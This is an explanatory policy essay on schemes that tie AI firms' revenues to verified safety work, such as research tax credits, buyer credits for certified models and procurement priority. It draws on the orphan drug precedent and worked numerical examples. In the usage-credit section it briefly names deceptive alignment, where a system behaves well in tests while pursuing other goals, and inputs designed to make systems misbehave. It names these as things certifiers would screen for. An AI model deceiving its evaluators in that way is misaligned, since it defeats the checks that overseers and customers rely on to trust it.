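# Tying AI firms' revenues to demonstrated safety investment

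## What it means to tie revenue to safety

An AI company largely decides for itself how much money, staff, computing power and care to put into making its systems less likely to cause harm. A revenue tie is a rule that makes the company's earnings rise or fall with that safety effort, as verified by someone outside the company. Economists and lawyers have proposed several for AI, including tax credits for safety research, purchase credits for buyers of certified systems, and prizes for firms that are safer than their rivals. The proposals are recent, and no government seems to have adopted one for AI firms, though hospitals, electric utilities and drug companies have worked under similar schemes.

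Suppose two companies, A and B, sell access to similar language models at the same price. Company A runs more tests before each release, employs more people to look for dangerous behaviour, and holds a model back when they find some. Company B does less of this and ships sooner. Business customers find both models equally useful, so A's extra spending brings in few extra sales. Now suppose the government gives customers a tax credit worth 10 percent of what they spend on independently certified models, and only A's model is certified. After the credit, A's model costs customers 10 percent less than B's. A can use this advantage to win customers, or it can raise its price by about 11 percent before B's model becomes cheaper. The legal scholar Arbel (2026) proposed a credit of this kind in *Catalytic Regulation*, with 10 percent as an illustrative figure.

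### Why firms may spend too little

The usual reason for intervening is an externality, a harm or benefit that a firm's choice causes for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the developer's cost of building the product. Firms have even less reason to prevent harm when it is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace.

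Catastrophic risk has the same structure, except that the firms are among the victims. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe at any one lab as destroying what every lab stands to gain. With three equal labs in the model, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If the three agreed to act as one, they would count all of the danger to themselves but still leave out the losses of everyone who does not own a lab.

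Rivalry makes this worse, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms join the race. A firm in that position may prefer a slower race but be unable to slow down alone.

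The market does give firms some incentive to invest in safety, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Such mistakes damage the agencies' reputations, so they invest in safety, and competition generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because a safer model benefits every agency but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in the fees it negotiates. The paper leaves out catastrophic risk, so its result applies to ordinary mistakes that customers notice and can blame on a particular business, and is a poor guide to harms they never see.

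### Orders and payments

Governments have mostly dealt with externalities through command-and-control regulation, which orders firms to meet a fixed requirement and punishes those that do not. *Regulatory and Non-Regulatory Approaches to Environmental Policy* (2024), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, distinguishes technology standards, which prescribe the equipment or method, from performance standards, which set a level firms must meet and let them choose the method. For AI, a technology standard might require every developer to run a particular test before release, and a performance standard might cap how often a model gives usable help with building a weapon.

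Either kind of rule sets a safety floor, a minimum level of safety, and a firm that has reached the floor has no further reason to improve. It may even have a reason not to. Stavins (2001) observes in *Lessons From the American Experiment With Market-Based Environmental Policies* that regulators may hold a business to a higher standard after it adopts a better technology.

In its simplest form, a revenue tie pays a firm for each additional unit of safety without requiring any particular level. The firm keeps adding safety until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. The EPA describes subsidies for cutting pollution the same way.

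A fine also changes what a firm earns, so the boundary between ordering safety and tying revenue to it is not as sharp as this suggests. The economist Joskow opens a review of American electricity regulation with the line "All regulation is incentive regulation", and treats the choice between traditional price-setting and performance-based schemes as a false dichotomy, because US states add the newer incentives on top of the older reviews. The useful distinction is how earnings change as a firm does more on safety. Under an order, earnings jump when the firm reaches the required minimum and stay flat above it, while under a per-unit tie they keep rising. A pass-or-fail certificate, like the one in the case of A and B, falls in between because firms may ignore it, but the reward stops growing once they have it.

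Governments can also combine orders with payments. EPA notes that command-and-control rules are almost always available as a backstop when other approaches miss their target. Audits alone are neither orders nor payments. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties. These audits could in principle provide the verification that an order or a payment needs.

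### What the rule rewards, and how the money arrives

Anyone designing a revenue tie has to decide what to measure. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the world. A similar division works for payments. An input measure counts what the firm puts into safety, such as dollars or computing power. A process measure records what the firm does, such as whether it runs specified tests and acts on the findings. A result measure tracks how safe the system proves to be, using test scores or recorded harm.

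Spending is the easiest of these to count but the furthest from the goal, because money spent on safety research may not improve safety. Results are closest to the goal, but Coglianese and Lazer stress that measuring them is often difficult or prohibitively expensive, and that regulators must do so whether they tax pollution, issue tradable permits, or set performance standards. In Coglianese and Lazer's view, the case for rules about how firms plan and manage is strongest where results are hard to measure and firms differ a lot.

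In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply that argument to AI, where they consider fixed barriers unrealistic. They argue for regulation, but the choice of what to measure is separate from the choice between ordering labs to act and paying them to. For example, a government could punish a lab for a bad testing process or pay it for a good one.

The designs also differ in what carries the reward to the firm.

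| Carrier | How the safer firm earns more |
|---|---|
| Tax bill | The firm pays less tax when it spends on safety research |
| Buyer's price | Customers get money back when they buy a certified system |
| Procurement | Government agencies favour the firm when they buy |
| Time on the market | The firm gets a longer period in which it alone can sell, or charge for, something |
| Regulator's prize | The firm wins money or a privilege for being safer than its rivals |
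| Regulated price | The regulator lets the firm collect more revenue when it performs well |

Arbel's proposals use several of these mechanisms, including priority in federal purchasing for firms that lead on safety. The idea of a regulated price comes from utility regulation. Britain's energy regulator sets what electricity networks may collect under a framework called RIIO, short for "Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Output", which Joskow says has greatly influenced American states. AI firms set their own prices, so RIIO is more useful to them as experience to learn from than as a template. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) would add insurance and due diligence to the list.

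Most measures of safety can be used with most financial incentives, but some pairs fit more naturally. Tax authorities already count research spending, so tax credits tend to reward inputs. Customers cannot inspect a lab, so they have to rely on a certificate, which is normally based on process or results.

### A worked example

A small model shows what economists like about paying per unit. Let *s* be the amount of safety a firm supplies. The market pays the firm *m* for each unit, through reputation and customers' trust, and supplying *s* units costs *a·s²/2*. The number *a* says how expensive safety is for that firm. The firm's gain from safety is

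*m·s − a·s²/2*.

One more unit of safety brings in *m* and costs about *a·s*, so each unit costs more than the last. The firm stops where the two are equal, at *s = m/a*. If the government adds a reward *t* per unit, the firm stops at *s = (m + t)/a* instead. A minimum safety requirement raises *s* to the required level if the firm would otherwise fall short, and changes nothing if the firm is already above it.

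In this example, *m* = 2, and safety costs firm B (*a* = 2) twice as much as firm A (*a* = 1). The government can either offer a reward of *t* = 8 or order both firms to supply 7.5 units.

| | Safety from A | Safety from B | Total safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward of 8 per unit | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Uniform floor of 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 84.4 |

The floor and the reward both yield 15 units, but the floor costs about an eighth more. Under the floor, B's last unit costs 15 and A's costs 7.5, so moving units from B to A would save money. The reward causes that shift, which continues until each firm's last unit costs 10 and moving more would save nothing. Stavins makes the same point about pollution, where standards tend to equalise how much firms do, while market incentives equalise what the last unit of cleanup costs them. He also cites a survey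 of eight air pollution studies in which command-and-control rules cost between 1.07 and 22 times as much as the cheapest alternative. In the example the ratio is 1.125, and it would be 1 if the two firms had the same costs.

(The squared cost term is a convenience. Tsoy uses a different curve, in which extra safety data reduces accidents by less and less. The cost advantage of the reward needs only that each further unit costs a firm more and that firms' costs differ.)

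A regulator could reach the low-cost outcome by ordering A to supply 10 units and B to supply 5, but it would have to know each firm's costs, and governments generally do not. The reward achieves the same outcome without that knowledge. However, a government that does not know *a* cannot predict how much safety a reward of 8 will buy, whereas a floor guarantees its minimum if everyone obeys it.

The 75 is what the firms spend on safety. The government pays more, 8 × 15 = 120, and 24 of that is for the three units the firms would have supplied anyway. Counting only the costs and revenues of safety, A's gain rises from 2 to 50 under the reward and B's from 1 to 25. Under the floor, A loses 13.1 and B loses 41.3. Tsoy finds the same pattern in a much richer model: subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public money, while strict minimum levels cut profits and may drive the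 provider out of the market. EPA warns that subsidies, by raising profits, can attract new firms and extra production, so that total pollution falls by less than each plant's does, or even rises.

The choice of measure matters here too. Suppose the government uses an input measure and pays 80 percent of each firm's safety costs. The firms again supply 10 and 5 units, and the government pays only 60. But a cost credit works by multiplying the motive the market already provides. If *m* were zero, because customers could not see the difference, a firm would supply no safety unless the government covered the full cost. A reward of 8 per unit would still get 8 units from A and 4 from B. A cost credit is therefore weakest for harms that the market gives firms no reason to prevent.

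All of this assumes that the regulator observes *s* correctly and that a unit of safety at one firm is equivalent to a unit at another.

A floor also requires observation, but the regulator only has to know whether a firm is above or below it. A per-unit reward requires accurate measurement at every level, because any error changes the payment. The EPA considers emissions taxes less suitable where releases are hard to measure, and Stavins found that environmental programmes with deficient monitoring or enforcement had been ineffective.

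Reductions are interchangeable when a pollutant is what EPA calls uniformly mixed, meaning it does the same damage wherever it comes from. For other pollutants, a trading scheme can leave hotspots, places where the concentration is particularly high. AI risk might be like these other pollutants. Suppose each unit of safety halves the chance that a firm's system causes a disaster, and both firms start with the same chance. Under the floor, their remaining chances add up to about 1.1 percent of what one firm started with. Under the reward, the same total amount of safety leaves about 3.2 percent, almost three times as much, and nearly all of it comes from B, which stopped at 5 units.

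Supporters of revenue ties and those who would rely on binding rules or liability disagree mainly about how far real AI firms depart from this assumption.

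## Tax credits for safety spending

The simplest way to tie an AI firm's revenue to safety is to count what the firm spends on it, without measuring how safe its systems are. A tax credit does this by letting the firm subtract part of that spending from the tax it owes. At a rate of 25 percent, each dollar spent on qualifying safety research lowers the firm's tax by 25 cents, whether or not the research works.

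A large part of the case for rewarding safety spending, rather than results, is that it helps pay for research that fails. Nobody knows which lines of safety research will succeed. If a government paid only for results, labs would bear the whole cost of failed attempts, and the government would need an agreed way to recognise a success. Drug development shows how common failure can be. KEI (2026), a group that works on drug pricing and access, counted 8,193 cases up to August 2026 in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had designated a drug as a treatment for a rare disease. About one in six had led to an approved treatment, though some of the rest may still succeed. The tax credit for rare-disease drugs helps pay for trials of drugs that fail as well as those that succeed.

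Safety research also benefits firms that did not pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this spillover and the large upfront cost of exploratory safety research probably lead AI firms to do too little of it. Economists justify public research grants on the same grounds, and the paper considers grants essential. A credit differs from a grant mainly in that the lab picks the project. This has some appeal because, as Haykel argues in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, leading developers have the expertise and the closest access to the most advanced systems. But a lab will tend to pick research that suits its own products.

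A tax credit for safety spending could use much of the system that already exists for research credits. The United States has a general credit for research spending above a base amount, which covers wages, supplies, contract research and computer rental, according to Tax Notes Federal's *Research Credit Audits* (2026). Computer rental matters because safety experiments on large models use a lot of computing power, although a lab that owns its data centres might need a different rule. Strike Tax's *Form 6765 Section G Becomes Mandatory in 2026* reports that, from the 2026 tax year, most claimants must also break down their research spending by product or process on their tax forms. A safety credit could build on these records, but tax officials would still have to decide which research was about safety, which the general credit does not require them to do. Compute Law Blog notes that building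 a custom machine learning model often qualifies for the general credit, so the credit also makes research on more powerful systems cheaper.

### Racing to Safety

In *Racing to Safety*, the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) make the fullest academic case for a safety credit. They estimate that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capability as in safety, and attribute this gap to the externality described in the previous section.

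The range is wide, and the ratio depends on what counts as safety. For example, an engineer who stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and more useful. A rough count of staff still supports the same conclusion. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

In the previous section's model, a 25 percent credit on all safety costs would raise the amount of safety each firm supplies by a third and its safety spending by about 78 percent. A lab that had been spending 100 times as much on capability as on safety would then spend about 56 times as much. Real labs could respond more or less strongly, but a credit of this size would narrow the gap without closing it.

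Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combine the research credit with a credit for people who buy secure AI products, and with recapture, which means taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and using the money for public safety work. A 2025 draft of the article, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also proposed letting firms write off safety research on better terms than work that only makes models more capable. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, lists the spending it would reward:

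- training staff in secure AI design
- alignment research, which tries to make systems behave as intended
- testing systems against malicious attacks
- interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its decisions

The draft acknowledges that these categories are imprecise. It proposes starting with broad categories that officials can verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documentation and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Arbel writes that the finished article adds audits and attestation, in which someone vouches for a firm's claims. According to Narotzki, the draft concedes that tax officials may lack the technical knowledge for this and may need retraining or outside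 experts.

Recapture makes the credit depend partly on results. A firm has to repay its tax benefits if its system later causes a significant safety failure. A lab that had claimed $10 million a year for five years would have $50 million at stake, which would give it a reason to care whether the research worked.

By itself, however, recapture would fall most heavily on the labs that spent the most on safety, because they claimed the most credits, and a lab that spent nothing would owe nothing. The amount a firm repays also depends on its past credits rather than on the harm. The 2025 draft dealt with this by adding tax surcharges for preventable risks, which a firm would owe even if it had never claimed a credit. The draft's abstract on TaxProf Blog lists "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as one of its four mechanisms. Surcharges make the package more coherent but harder to present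 as a reward, and they require the government to decide what counts as unsafe, which a credit on spending was supposed to avoid.

### A 25 percent credit

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for which Haykel wrote, published a more concrete proposal in March 2025. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers a 25 percent credit for research in eight areas: AI governance, security, safety, alignment, transparency, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. "Safety" here means only robustness and fail-safe mechanisms. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, with advice from other agencies, and it would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

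The list is broad, and some of it overlaps with ordinary product development. Customers already pay for better ways to work with AI, for example. Since a credit on costs strengthens whatever motive a firm already has, much of the new spending would probably go to the areas with the most commercial value. The credit applies a single rate to all eight areas, whereas *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that governments should match tax policy to the specific harm they want to reduce.

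ARI attaches three conditions. The firm must spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. It must publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It must also maintain a public safety framework, a document that explains how it will test its models as they become more capable and what it will do if they become dangerous.

Publication spreads the benefits of the research and lets outsiders judge it. It also gives competitors the findings, so part of the credit compensates firms for sharing them. The framework requirement adds a process measure to a scheme that otherwise counts inputs. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had a framework, so the requirement would have changed little for the largest firms at the time.

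Haykel illustrates the credit with an imaginary developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25 percent credit would be worth $10 million, reducing Matrix's tax bill from $210 million to $200 million at the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent. However, Haykel calls the $10 million "the tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, and exempting that amount from tax would save only $2.1 million.

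The condition about the previous year's spending is ambiguous too. A firm that spends more than it did the year before might get the credit on everything it spends, as in Haykel's calculation, or only on the increase. Under the second reading, if Matrix spent $36 million the year before, the increase is $4 million and the credit is $1 million.

| Rule | Calculation | Benefit to Matrix | Benefit per dollar of safety spending |
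|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on all qualifying spending | 25% × $40 million | $10 million | 25 cents |
| Tax exemption for a quarter of qualifying spending | 21% × $10 million | $2.1 million | 5.25 cents |
| Credit on the increase only | 25% × $4 million | $1 million | 2.5 cents |

The cheapest rule for the government could in principle have as strong an effect as the most expensive one, because a research director deciding whether to fund one more project looks at the credit on that project. The last rule still gives a credit of 25 cents on the dollar for it, but no longer subsidizes the $36 million that Matrix might have spent anyway.

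The moving baseline weakens the incentive. An extra dollar of spending this year earns Matrix a 25-cent credit but raises next year's baseline by a dollar. If Matrix's spending keeps growing, the higher baseline reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. Matrix then gains only the use of 25 cents for a year, worth about 2 cents at a 10 percent interest rate.

If the credit applied to all spending once a firm passed last year's total, Matrix would get nothing for spending $36 million and about $9 million for spending slightly more. It would also have a reason to raise its safety budget in small steps, because a large increase would be hard to beat the following year.

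A lower baseline would help. In 2017 the US Senate considered applying the rare-disease drug credit to spending above half of a company's average for the previous three years, as RAPS (2017), an association of regulatory professionals, reported. If Matrix had spent $36 million a year over that period, its baseline would be $18 million and its credit $5.5 million. An extra dollar of research would still reduce later credits, but Matrix would keep about half of the 25 cents that dollar earned.

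A firm that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit is worth nothing to it that year. AI developers often spend more than they earn while they grow. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable. If Matrix made a loss and the credit were refundable, the Treasury would send it $10 million in cash. If the credit were transferable, Matrix could sell it to a profitable company, probably for a little less.

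The rare-disease credit is less generous. Companies can carry it forward to later years (Yin 2006, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*). If Matrix had to wait five years for its first taxable profit, a $10 million credit would be worth about $6.2 million today at the same 10 percent interest rate. A credit without refunds or transfers would therefore favour established, profitable companies over newer ones that do the same research.

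### The orphan drug precedent

Supporters of a safety credit often point to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because these had too few patients to repay the cost of development. Yin notes that companies marketed only ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act. The Act offered a tax credit worth 50 percent of the cost of clinical trials. According to KEI, treatments for rare diseases made up 7 percent of new drug approvals in 2000 and 53 percent from 2020 to 2025.

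The credit does not account for all of this. The Act also offered seven years of exclusive sales, and companies are exempt from the FDA's usual fees, as *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions* describes. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* observes that the most profitable price for a new orphan drug also appears to be higher than it was in 1983, which makes more of these drugs worth developing with or without a credit.

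Yin's study comes closer to isolating the effect of the Act. Yin compared the change in the number of new clinical trials for rare diseases with the change for uncommon diseases that had too many patients to qualify. The Act led to an estimated 68 percent more new trials a year for rare diseases that doctors had long recognised. Yin treats the tax credit as the main incentive, because exclusive sales added little for drugs that already had patents.

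That is good evidence that a research credit can work, but the gains were uneven. For the rarest diseases, trials increased only in the first few years, probably because companies revived drugs they had shelved. The increase persisted among rare diseases with more patients. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) explains that a tax credit cuts the cost of research but adds nothing to revenue, so it has less effect where there is little revenue to earn.

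As in the previous section's model, a credit on costs has the least effect where the market offers little reward. Research that makes a business chatbot more reliable is like developing a drug for a rare disease with a reasonable number of patients. No individual customer will pay for research on preventing a catastrophe, so it is closer to developing drugs for the rarest diseases. If the comparison holds, a safety credit would do the least to reduce the risks that worry its supporters most.

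The Act's history also shows how much depends on the definition of what qualifies. At first a company had to prove that its drug would be unprofitable. Few companies responded, and critics blamed the difficulty of proving this. In 1984 Congress allowed any drug for a disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients to qualify. Yin estimates that, even with this limit, about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificially narrow versions of more common diseases. AI safety research has no boundary as clear as a number of patients.

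Yin studied a credit twice as large as the one ARI wants. Congress halved the orphan drug credit to 25 percent starting in 2018, which let researchers study the effect of the reduction. Before the cut, patient groups warned that abolishing the credit would lead to 33 percent fewer orphan drugs, Global Genes reported. Drug developers and policy scholars told BioCentury that they expected little effect from the smaller cut, because companies still had stronger incentives such as high prices. In a master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, Yang (2022) found fewer drugs in development after the cut, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The sample was small and the study period short, so this is weak evidence either way.

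Using Treasury estimates, KEI calculates that the smaller credit still cost $14.7 billion from 2018 to 2025, or about $70 million for each new orphan drug approved in those years.

### Do rich firms need the money?

The largest AI developers can afford more safety research without help from taxpayers, a complaint also made about companies that receive the orphan drug credit. Endpoints News' *When orphan drugs are blockbusters* describes a study of 315 drugs in which the typical orphan drug earned $719 million in its first five years, compared with $812 million for other drugs. One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposed that companies repay the credit when a drug earns so much that they would probably have developed it without the credit. Recapture under Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal depends on harm, so a lab that became very profitable and had no accidents would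 keep the full credit.

Arbel replies that drug companies were rich in 1983 too. In this view, the credit changed where companies spent their next dollar rather than solving a shortage of money. A safety credit would similarly affect how a research director uses the next team of engineers or the next cluster of chips.

Both Arbel and ARI support this with the example of OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on severe risks from AI. Arbel writes that the team ended up with 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI used the rest of the promised computing power for other things and disbanded the team in less than a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote after resigning that it had struggled to get enough computing power.

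The episode is good evidence for Arbel's diagnosis but weaker evidence for a 25 percent credit. The credit would cut the cost of a dollar's worth of safety research to 75 cents. If a lab values the best alternative use of the same chips at a dollar, the credit changes its decision when it values the research at 80 cents, but not when it values it at 50. A credit can therefore change close decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this was one. The broken promise supports making such promises enforceable at least as strongly as it supports a credit.

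The general research credit reduces the effect further. Leyton's *Standalone Value, Transactional Survivability, and Diligence Readiness under IRC § 45C* explains that drug companies cannot claim both the general credit and the orphan drug credit on the same dollars. If Congress applied that rule to AI, the tax advantage of safety research over capability research would be only the difference between the two credits. ARI says its credit should complement existing research incentives, which suggests it wants labs to be able to claim both.

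Arbel's argument about the next dollar also applies only to research the lab would not have done otherwise. A credit for research it had already planned frees up cash that it can spend on making its models more powerful. Using a model, Jensen found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often make the outcome less safe.

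### Credits and mandates in Congress

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favor credits over mandates largely for political reasons. They think rules forcing labs to bear the cost of their risks are mostly infeasible, because American policymakers see AI as a race with China and believe such rules would slow only American firms. A credit makes safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. When ARI began lobbying for its credit, Axios similarly reported that Republicans had virtually no appetite for new AI regulation.

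ARI wanted Congress to put the credit into its 2025 budget bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. The new law again lets companies deduct research costs immediately, as Bloomberg Law's *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn't a Victory, It's a Reset* describes, but the deduction applies to capability research as much as to safety research. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted that no tax incentive for AI security audits had advanced beyond the proposal stage.

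No legislature appears to have enacted a tax credit for AI safety spending by early December 2026. Bills in Congress propose other AI-related tax measures. A House bill would give companies a 30 percent credit for training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. A Senate bill from July 2026 would make tax benefits for data centres depend on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would tie revenue to energy and water use rather than safety.

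Mandates, meanwhile, have gained support. Members of both parties back bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk-management framework, according to Crowell & Moring. One is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft by a Republican and a Democrat. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In mid-September it was still waiting for a committee hearing. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

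The claim that credits can pass where mandates cannot was more convincing in early 2025 than it is now. Congress has enacted neither, and mandates have more visible support. Arbel's more modest claim, that credits are compatible with every other kind of regulation, does not depend on which passes first. For instance, if the FRONTIER Act became law, the organisations that review developers' safety work could also help the IRS check the developers' claims for a credit.

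## Rewarding certified systems through sales

A tax credit for research makes safety work cheaper, but a firm still needs a reason to use the results in the products it sells. A government can provide that reason by helping certified systems sell more or sell sooner. It can cut their price to customers, buy them itself, or shorten the wait before they reach buyers.

A sales-based reward can be much larger than a research credit, because AI firms' sales are much larger than their safety budgets. A 25 percent credit on $200 million of safety research is worth $50 million, while a 10 percent advantage on $10 billion of sales is worth $1 billion. Only systems that pass certification earn the reward, so a firm has to put its research into practice to collect it. Unlike a credit on costs, the reward works even if customers do not care about safety, because they still like a lower price.

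Governments are large customers and can often change what they buy without a new law. A California executive order from March 2026 calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*.

### The AI Safety Usage Credit

AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. In April 2026, Arbel proposed an "AI Safety Usage Credit" that businesses and individuals could claim on each token they bought from a certified service. The first section's example of a 10 percent credit follows this proposal.

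The certificate would cover properties that Arbel thinks the market does not fully reward. These include resistance to inputs designed to make a system misbehave, safeguards against autonomous misuse, and reasoning that people can interpret. The certifier would also look for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in tests while pursuing other goals. The 2025 draft had a similar "AI Reliability Credit". A summary on Arbel's website gives bias mitigation and data protection as examples of what that credit would cover, and business customers have more reason to pay for those themselves. Arbel concedes that nobody has a comprehensive set of criteria yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

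How much a 10 percent credit achieves depends on how readily customers switch. Suppose vendors A and B each charge $10 per million tokens and split a $1 billion market equally. Each vendor's share is proportional to the price its customers pay, raised to the power −5. If only A has the certificate, its customers pay $9 after the credit, and A's share of the market becomes

*9⁻⁵ / (9⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵) ≈ 63%*.

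If customers are less sensitive to price, with a power of −2, A's share rises only to about 55 percent. The table assumes list prices and total use stay the same, and A keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit.

| | Power of −5 | Power of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's share with the credit | 63% | 55% |
| A's extra sales | $129 million | $52 million |
| A's extra profit | $51 million | $21 million |
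| Cost to the government | $63 million | $55 million |

The extra profit is the most that A would spend each year to earn the certificate. If the necessary safety work costs $40 million a year, a 10 percent credit is enough when the power is −5 but falls well short when it is −2. At −2, the government would have to offer about 18 percent to make the work worthwhile, and about 23 percent to give A a 63 percent share. The 10 percent credit is also poor value at −2, because nearly all of the $55 million goes to customers who would have chosen A anyway.

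Either power could be realistic, because some companies have built their software around one model and may find it expensive to switch, while others use software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model and can switch immediately. A large price gap matters more than which power is right. If B charged half as much as A, the credit would raise A's share only from 3 to 5 percent, even with a power of −5.

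B can respond by cutting its price, which wins back some customers, or by getting certified too. If both are certified, they split the market equally again and the government pays $100 million a year. But with a power of −5, a vendor that lost its certificate would drop to a 37 percent share. The credit can therefore keep firms meeting the standard after the sales advantage has disappeared.

The credit also has to influence whoever chooses the model. A startup that makes a loss would need a refundable credit, and an engineer who picks a model may never see the saving on the employer's tax return. The credit may also increase total use by lowering the price. If use grew by 11 percent, harm per token would have to fall by 10 percent to keep total harm constant.

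### Foreign developers and the energy precedent

Arbel also argues that paying buyers gives the United States some influence over developers outside its jurisdiction. A foreign lab that wanted American customers would have to earn the certificate or sell at a disadvantage. The precedent is American tax credits for energy-efficient appliances, vehicles and building systems. According to Arbel, Korean appliance manufacturers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned products to qualify.

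The mechanism is plausible, but Arbel does not estimate how much of the redesign was due to the credits. Manufacturers also had to meet US efficiency standards for many of these products, with or without a credit.

Energy efficiency is easier to reward through sales than AI safety. An efficient refrigerator saves its buyer money on electricity, so a credit for buying one adds to a reason they already have, but buyers save nothing by choosing a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. A laboratory can also measure a refrigerator's power use, whereas the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

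A foreign lab could also sell a certified model in the United States and a less careful one elsewhere. The credit would have little effect on models that anyone can download, because companies that run them on their own computers don't buy tokens.

### The AI Safety Charter

Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which firms that demonstrated leadership on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, lighter regulatory compliance and access to government datasets for safety research. Its model is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, partly through government purchasing.

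Much of the Charter's value comes from letting labs start selling sooner. A lab that expected $20 million a month from classified work would sell $60 million more in its first year if its staff got their clearances three months earlier. Drug regulators similarly reward companies that carry out certain studies with extra months of exclusive sales. Lighter compliance requirements are a riskier reward because they reduce scrutiny of certified firms, some of which may not deserve their certificates.

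Warp Speed also placed very large orders in advance, while the Charter, as Arbel describes it, offers only priority. Priority is worth a lot to a lab competing for a big contract but almost nothing to one that sells mainly to private customers.

Arbel has a separate proposal for safety techniques that rivals could copy. A lab that invented one would have to license it on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms for a modest royalty. More useful techniques would earn more because more labs would adopt them. However, the proposal would work only for techniques that a lab can patent and detect in a rival's products.

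### What governments require when they buy AI

No government seems to have adopted anything like the Charter. Existing purchasing rules mostly set conditions that every supplier must meet.

In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the US government's purchasing, issued a contract clause for language models that handle government data. The clause lets the government test a model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers must also give agencies a way to oversee and intervene in what the model does, and report within 72 hours any security incident that may affect government data.

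Because of the right to suspend a model, a supplier can lose its contract over a bad test result, but it earns nothing extra for an excellent one. Certification does make subcontractors a little easier to hire. Contractors have to check that their subcontractors can handle government data, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that they can use existing audits and certifications as evidence.

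The clause also requires contractors to use systems developed and operated in the United States as much as possible. A foreign lab would therefore struggle to win federal sales by being safer, even if being safer helped it win private customers.

Purchasing power can serve goals other than safety. An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that GSA removed most references to those principles from its clause after criticism, but that suppliers may still have to provide documentation about them.

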